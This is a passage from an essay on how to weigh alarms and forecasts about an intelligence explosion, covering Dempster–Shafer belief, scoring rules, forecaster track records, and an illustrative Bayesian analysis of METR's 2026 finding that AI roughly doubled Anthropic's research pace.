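A range of priors shows how much people disagree, but not how much any of them knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) sets out the mathematics of belief functions, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which underlies the "belief" and "plausibility" that CSET recommends. For the die with one known star, two blank faces and three unseen ones, the belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. If someone insists on a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

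Lohn writes this state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to 1. They are certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N). An expert who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 25% could hold very different views:

| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
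|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert in the first row has all the relevant evidence, and most of it is against a catastrophe. The expert in the second row has almost no relevant evidence. If a small discovery moved 0.003 from ignorance to certainty in a catastrophe, the second expert's probability would jump from 25% to 57%.

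The sceptics and the concerned group could have the same belief in a catastrophe. Lohn shows that C could be 0.0005 for both, with N at 0.4995 for the sceptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against a catastrophe is. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the concerned group also had positive arguments, such as the fate of less intelligent species. Asking the participants separately how strong the evidence was on each side would have settled it, but nobody did. Asking experts this takes little effort and is the most useful part of the proposal.

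The probability formula is less convincing because it assigns an event a probability of 100% whenever someone has even slight evidence for it and none against it.

The scheme also has trouble with alarms when the base rate is unknown. A standard way to write an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 is C = 18/19, N = 0 and I = 1/19. Combining this with the company's 2% base rate of drug use by the usual rule gives a 28% probability that Sara uses drugs, the same as Bayes' rule gives. If the base rate is instead treated as unknown and entered as pure ignorance, the belief that she uses drugs is 95%. An observer who did the same for an intelligence explosion would believe nearly every alarm, because the scheme would treat a missing base rate as no evidence against the event.

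Combining several experts raises further difficulties. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn works through several ways of combining them:

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
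| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance. Both assume the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who have read the same papers about AI risk. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling.

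Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The rule discards everything on which they conflict, which leaves a tumour as the certain diagnosis. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and adds that combining conflicting evidence can produce a belief and a plausibility that do not bound the probability. Experts also have less practice at estimating these quantities than at estimating probabilities.

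### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Very low priors usually rest on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. Your overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

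Such flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument did not correct for possible survivorship bias in the record it used. After correcting for this, they still found a very low risk.

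The formula makes a large difference to the priors from Hanson's growth modes, which were 0.005% when counted in years and 23% when counted in doublings of output. If someone is 90% sure that years are the right unit, the 10% chance they give to doublings contributes 2.3 percentage points, so their prior is about 2.3%. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 then raises it to 31%, whereas it would raise a prior of 0.005% to only 0.1%.

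If the argument behind an estimate of 40% is flawed, the true probability could be higher or lower, and Ord and colleagues say the correction matters little for moderate probabilities anyway. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so any large correction must be upward. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument should lower a probability very close to 100%, so the formula also counts against certainty that an explosion is coming.

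The drawback is that P(X | not A) is another prior, and often a harder one to estimate, because it is the probability of the event if the best available argument fails. In Hanson's case, a rival calculation provides it. Without one, two people can put any numbers they like into the formula and disagree as much as before. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments for the same conclusion, since a flaw in one would not affect the others.

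### The odds behind a choice

A Bayesian can reply that none of these methods avoids the prior, because a decision implies odds whether or not anyone states them. In the government's case, the full response has a lower expected loss than carrying on only if the probability of an explosion is above 4/14, or 29%. With a likelihood ratio of 19, that requires a prior above 2.1%. So the government acts as if its prior were above 2.1% if it responds fully, and below 2.1% if it carries on, which includes waiting for better evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly argues that risk management in general has to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

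The partial response seems to be an exception, because no probability makes it the best of the three. A Bayesian would call that a reason to reject it. A government could instead choose the full response with a probability of 5/7 and otherwise carry on. Its expected loss would be 2.9 whether the alarm was true or false, which is better than the partial response's certain loss of 3. The argument is valid, but few governments could defend deciding by lottery.

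Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your credence in the event ranges from 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so you might refuse both. Elga claimed that no reasonable rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both. Other philosophers then found one that does, which Elga acknowledged in an erratum. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend imprecise credences and argue that people who have them can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

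The Bayesian reply is also weaker than it may seem, because a single decision shows only whether the government's implied prior is above or below 2.1%, and that threshold changes with the assumed losses. Two people with priors of 3% and 25% would both choose the full response, and might never find out that they disagreed.

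## Whether forecasts and alarms about a single event can be scored

McClelland recommended signal detection theory to intelligence agencies as a way to score their analysts' performance. An agency that logs its alarms and later learns which were true can tell whether its analysts are improving and which of them to trust. This is the theory's main use, but also the hardest to apply to a one-off transition. Analysts can still put a credence into Bayes' rule, but they can't build a track record from one event.

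### Why one alarm leaves little to score

One event yields at most one hit or one miss. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion by 2035 a probability of 2%, another gives it 20%, and you think each is equally likely to have the right number. If the explosion happens by then, your confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50% to 91%, because the second gave it ten times the probability the first did. If it doesn't, your confidence in the first should rise only from 50% to 55%, because the first gave that outcome 98% and the second gave it 80%. Both forecasts make no explosion by 2035 much more likely, so you will probably learn very little about which is right.

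An alarm without a deadline can never be scored as a miss. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine had a deadline, the end of the twentieth century, so The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, can list it as wrong. Had Good written "one day", the forecast would still be open. But "wrong" is a harsh label for a forecast that was only "more probable than not", since events with a probability of 55% fail to happen 45% of the time.

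Prevention creates a different problem, because a successful response makes a true alarm look false. A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a large asteroid on course for Earth. People would probably try to divert it and might well succeed, in which case the predicted impact would not happen. Suppose a government receives ten alarms, six of which would have ended in disaster, and its response averts five of the six. The record will show one hit and nine apparent false alarms, a false-alarm share of 90% when the true share was 40%.

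The same commenter points out that a forecast can mislead when it factors in the expected response. If everyone expects diverting the asteroid to work, the probability of an impact is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the diversion because of that. For asteroids, the remedy is to state the risk if nobody acted. The commenter doubts that this is possible for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, so it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean.

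### What a resolvable alarm has to specify

To be scorable, an alarm needs at least:

- an observable event, with a threshold;
- a deadline;
- a probability;
- a named judge or data source;
- a rule for what happens if people act on the alarm.

For example, a forecaster might give a 30% probability that world output, as measured by the World Bank, grows by more than 20% in a single year before 2040, and declare the forecast void if governments halt the training of large AI systems first. The last clause protects the forecaster from being marked wrong for a successful warning, but it also removes from the record the alarms that people took most seriously.

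An alarm can also lose its meaning when it is made precise. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether AI will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters put the probability at 96%. But the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% and think that an AI system could pass those exams without much else changing.

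Another approach is to make many dated predictions about the steps leading to the event. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Grades like these can show well before the deadline that a forecaster's timetable is too fast or too slow. They can't test the claim that the last steps follow from the earlier ones, which is what people mostly disagree about.

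### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once the answer to a question is known, forecasters usually grade the forecast with one of two formulas. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under these definitions, lower scores are better.

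| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.22 |

Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means forecasters expect their best score from stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 30% and states q has an expected Brier score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest at q = 0.3.

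The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when an event that a forecaster had nearly ruled out happens anyway. Suppose one person always answers 1% and another always answers one in a million. Each time the event doesn't happen, the first scores slightly worse. If it happens once, the second falls behind by as much as the first would over about 900 times it doesn't happen under the logarithmic score, or about 200 under the Brier score. Someone who had answered 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later forecasts could make up for.

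Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has a reason to report its upper end, so published risk estimates may be too high. This incentive exists, but it doesn't clearly distort the estimates. Someone who thinks the right number is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million does best by answering about 0.5%, which is also the probability they should use as a prior.

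### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

They also argue that no practical track record could reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always states that probability, while G raises anything below 1% to 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

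The result follows in three steps, where ε is G's floor of 1%:

1. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G give different answers on only 1% of events.
2. Even on those events G's answer is off by less than a percentage point. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier score.
3. Luck moves a single score by far more than that, typically by about 0.5 under the logarithmic score and 0.2 under the Brier score. Averaging N forecasts shrinks the effect of luck only by a factor of √N, so N has to grow with the square of luck's size relative to the advantage.

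N is therefore proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the hundred million and the trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, and including them brings the answers closer to 2 billion and 2 trillion forecasts each, which strengthens their point.

The assumptions matter much more than the constants. The most important assumption is that F and G forecast *different* events, so one of them may get luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Nearly all of those questions still do little to distinguish F from G, because an even spread of probabilities puts only one event in a hundred below 1%. With questions only from that range, about 1,000 would be enough. If G gave a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events that actually had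 a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen. If G's forecasts were right, about three would be expected to happen, and the probability of none happening would be only 5%.

So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimates "empirically undetectable". A tournament that asked everybody the same few hundred questions about rare events could detect large overestimates. But the questions would have to be about things like epidemics, bank failures and asteroid near-misses, because there aren't hundreds of intelligence explosions to ask about. Someone who overestimates the risk of epidemics may not overestimate the risk of an intelligence explosion. Their separate objection, the reference class problem, is stronger.

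### Track records on short-term questions

If forecasts of an event can't be scored, the next best option may be to trust forecasters who have done well on related questions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test of this so far. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on short-term accuracy in 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

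Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields did about equally well, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it also did not beat trend extension.

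The institute attributes the success of "nothing will change" partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Track records in general can mislead in this way, since someone who always predicts no change would also have an excellent record on any one-off transition until the day it began.

On AI the participants were badly surprised. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

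| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are weaker evidence for the experts' higher estimates of AI risk than they may seem, because all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. If the results were independent, they would favor the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. The experts on climate technology, by contrast, expected too much progress. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure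 was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts in general expect too much of their own technology, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations were more accurate.

Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with long-run estimates of risk, but this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the groups of participants differed little in accuracy and there were only 38 questions. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, an essay in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 separate questions. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

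Even a clear correlation would not show whether the skill carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that forecast. They accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence about future AI milestones, and an intelligence explosion is closer to an AI milestone than an alien landing is to an election, but it would also depend on governments, companies and chip supplies. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's much-admired earlier scenario. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

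### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring doesn't use the outcome at all. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe a method in which the organizer splits accomplished forecasters into two separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, your best strategy is to work out the truth yourself.

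They illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Any answer wins if everyone gives it. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone among them always does the careful work, and all expect careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million is a sensible answer.

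Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them ten questions about the coming weeks, such as oil prices and Covid cases. The first group competed on accuracy, the second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random prize draw. The first two groups were almost equally accurate (median standardized errors of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both did better than the third (−0.34). On another measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

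The incentive works on ordinary questions, but the superforecasters in the experiment were themselves competing on accuracy about real outcomes. For a one-off transition, each team would be predicting the forecasts of another team that couldn't be scored against outcomes either. The mathematical model behind the method assumes that each forecaster's private information is centred on the truth. If everyone's information erred by the same amount in the same direction, the forecasters would agree just as closely, and so receive the same scores, as if it had been centred on the truth.

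Reciprocal scoring also works only if forecasters expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. In the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, participants worked carefully for eight weeks, and the sceptics ended at a median of 0.12% while the concerned group ended at 20%. Under reciprocal scoring, a concerned participant matched against a team of sceptics would do best to answer 0.12%, whatever they believed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians from the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, now give later forecasters an obvious number to copy, so estimates could converge even if no one has learned anything.

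Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using the same approach to judge which questions are most informative and which explanations are most insightful. That seems a better use of it, because a sceptic and a worried expert who can't agree on a probability might still agree that a question is good.

### Pooling many one-off events

Forecasters can be graded on a large collection of one-off events, such as elections, wars and mergers. The test is whether their forecasts are calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of the events to which they gave a 20% chance happen. If a well-calibrated person makes 100 forecasts of 20%, roughly 12 to 28 of the events should occur.

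Calibration is a modest standard, though, because a forecaster can meet it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a fifth of the questions in a contest resolve as "yes", a person who answers 20% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. This is why contests also use the Brier or logarithmic score. Pooling forecasts can also hide a large error about one kind of event. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 events a 2% chance, so that about 20 should happen. That forecast is right for 950 of them, but the other 50 are technological upheavals that each have a true probability of 10%. The expected total rises only from 20 to 24, and luck alone often produces a difference of that size. The forecaster can therefore have a good record over the whole pool while being badly wrong about the events that most resemble an intelligence explosion.

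An organizer could score forecasts about upheavals separately, but fifty upheavals provide only a rough test. Someone also has to decide what counts as an upheaval before the outcomes are known, so that potential upheavals that never happened stay on the list.

### Human and AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have made pooled tests much larger and cheaper, and by 2026 these systems forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, many of which are about novel, one-off events. The institute had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so the comparison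 relies on a statistical adjustment. In a more direct contest over the summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was far too small to be significant, and it had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, attributes the bots' rise largely to the amount of work they can do, which lets them base nearly every part of a forecast on historical base rates.

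That advantage should help least with an unprecedented event, which has no base rate to look up. "Novel" market questions are mostly new instances of familiar things, such as a particular company going public.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% probability to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem within the year, and AI solved one in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. The misses are too many and too consistently in one direction to be bad luck, though a single 5% event happening could be. Forecasters did much better on AI's economic effects, where most correctly expected little change in output or employment by now, but they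 may just be good at predicting that things will stay the same.

Judging an alarm also requires a skill that most contests don't measure: estimating how likely the transition is if a certain sign appears. Alexander reports that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. A new benchmark is in preparation. Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder still, because we can observe what happens with the intervention or without it, but not both.

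To get round this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game many times, change one thing and see how often the outcome changes. In principle, they could score even a warning that prompts prevention, by replaying the game without the warning. But the game has fixed rules, so everything that happens in it is within a set of possibilities its designers already knew.

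## Applying the methods to the 2026 acceleration of AI research

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with a change of this kind. Someone who treats the estimate as an alarm doesn't know its hit rate or false-alarm rate, and has to use a prior that other people will dispute.

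### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

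The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, these scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

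Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

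Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't work out how probable the hidden data would be if an explosion were coming. They can only treat METR as the detector and estimate how likely it would be to reach this conclusion.

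METR has no long record as a detector, but it had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought was uninformative because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the report. METR probably doesn't raise alarms indiscriminately, since it accepted the reassuring conclusion even though it rejected Anthropic's argument for it.

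### An alarm that a forecast can set off

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Zinner (2026) explains in detail in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

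In August Anthropic said publicly that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed that threshold already. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not yet been crossed. Defensible analyses of similar data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so an estimate of 1.97 is not reliably distinguishable from 2.

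On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated one day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold.

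Such a rule makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only months after the research behind it. An alarm based on observation therefore comes late, as it does with any change-point rule. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Allowing expectations to count as evidence also produces more false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule based on observation alone catches 60% of explosions in time and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where none is coming. Allowing expectations raises these rates to 90% and 20%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 12 to 4.5. At a prior of 10%, an alarm now raises the probability to 33% instead of 57%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1% instead of 4%. A company that mainly wants time to prepare may reasonably prefer the second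 rule.

Outsiders have more trouble with the announcement, because a forecast depends partly on the forecaster's prior. If Anthropic's staff started with a high prior, they would expect a doubling on fairly weak evidence, and a reader who treated the announcement as new data would unknowingly adopt some of that prior. Readers would need to see the forecasts to separate the prior from the evidence, but Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Without those details, nobody can later show that the alarm was false.

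### Rival explanations of a faster trend

A trend in AI capability can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they don't explain the newer rise by themselves. But the acceleration attributed to them shows that accelerations with other causes are not especially rare.

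The newer rise might be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), grants that the public models alone could show one step up, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could still make the later pace look better than it is. The estimate also depends on where one puts the change point. When Anthropic first measured the effect in April, it got a speed-up of 1.86 times if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, released a few months later.

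An extra supply of compute is the most obvious cause of a single jump. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but companies also use compute to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as productive, progress would be 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. If Anthropic also quadrupled its research compute to keep up with the new ideas, progress would be 4 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, and that allowing for it lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. The argument relies on this incentive, and whether to credit AI with compute that Anthropic bought because AI made it more useful is partly a matter of definition. The distinction matters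 for forecasting, though, because AI systems can't copy chips as they copy software. A speed-up that needs ever more research compute can continue only as fast as Anthropic can obtain it.

The models may have improved mostly at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and its link to messier work is uncertain. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index can also understate progress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal model that scored only 1.5 points above its predecessor, about a month's progress, but did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. In late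 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Another possibility is that AI really is speeding up research but will soon hit a bottleneck. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled this for coding, using assumptions that some colleagues dispute. In the simplest case, researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double their output.

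Anthropic may already have got past limits of that kind, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the growth of training compute hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. (If each had contributed half of the old growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.) Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
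2. Researchers need compute as well as labour to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the required gain may be about 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 12 times. The agreement is striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and step 2 depends on an assumed formula. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, labour has to account for less of the speed-up.

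The third step also helps distinguish a temporary boost from self-reinforcing growth. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain a doubled pace. The acceleration fades if that help grows more slowly, but if it grows faster, each improvement speeds up the next, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

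### From the finding to a probability

The event here is an intelligence explosion that begins by the end of 2028. The finding is METR's published conclusion that the pace had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. The table starts from a prior of 10% for the event and divides the remaining 90% among four scenarios without an explosion. All the percentages are illustrative.

| State of the world | Before the finding | Chance of the finding | After the finding |
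|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting or temporary speed-up | 45% | 2% | 5% |
| One-time jump | 13.5% | 10% | 8% |
| Better fit to the tasks measured | 13.5% | 10% | 8% |
| AI help that soon meets bottlenecks | 18% | 40% | 43% |
| Self-reinforcing growth | 10% | 60% | 36% |

The 60% in the last row is well below 100% because an explosion might begin at another company, or might not have been visible by October 2026. The chance of the finding without an explosion averages 12% over the first four rows. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60/12, or 5, much lower than the drug test's 19.

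Most of that 12% comes from the fourth row. METR's finding is good evidence that AI is helping with research, but the finding is only 1.5 times as probable if growth is self-reinforcing as it is if AI's help soon meets bottlenecks. The fourth row is the most probable of the five even after accounting for this finding.

The likelihood ratio also varies from person to person, because it depends on what they expected if no explosion was coming. Someone who thought progress was almost certainly steady should be more impressed by the evidence than someone who already believed AI was speeding up research. In the next table, the first person gives 80% of the no-explosion probability to steady progress and 10% to temporary AI help, and the last person reverses these numbers. Both split the remaining 10% equally between the other two explanations.

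| Expected without an explosion | Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 0.5% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly steady progress | 9.1 | 4% | 50% | 90% |
| The mixture in the first table | 5 | 2.5% | 36% | 83% |
| Mostly temporary help from AI | 1.8 | 0.9% | 17% | 64% |

The low prior is the probability that AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, according to the calendar-year version of Davidson's method. The high prior is Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast of a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Neither is exactly the probability of an explosion, but they show how far apart reasonable priors can be.

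Very little in this calculation comes from measurement:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Speed-up of 1.9 times | Measured, but METR's choice of analysis can move it from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| No faster growth in training compute | METR's reading of Anthropic's internal data |
| Researchers 12 times as productive | Staff polls |
| 80% of the acceleration due to AI | METR's guess, partly from redacted evidence |
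| Chance of the finding in each state of the world | Judged |
| Prior, and its division among the rivals | Judged |

The judged inputs are still open to argument. For example, one of METR's analyses gave only 1.1, so a sceptic might say that steady progress had a 10% chance of producing the finding, rather than 2%. That would lower the middle likelihood ratio from 5 to 3.8, which would change the result much less than the choice of prior does.

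### A test in which AI did poorly

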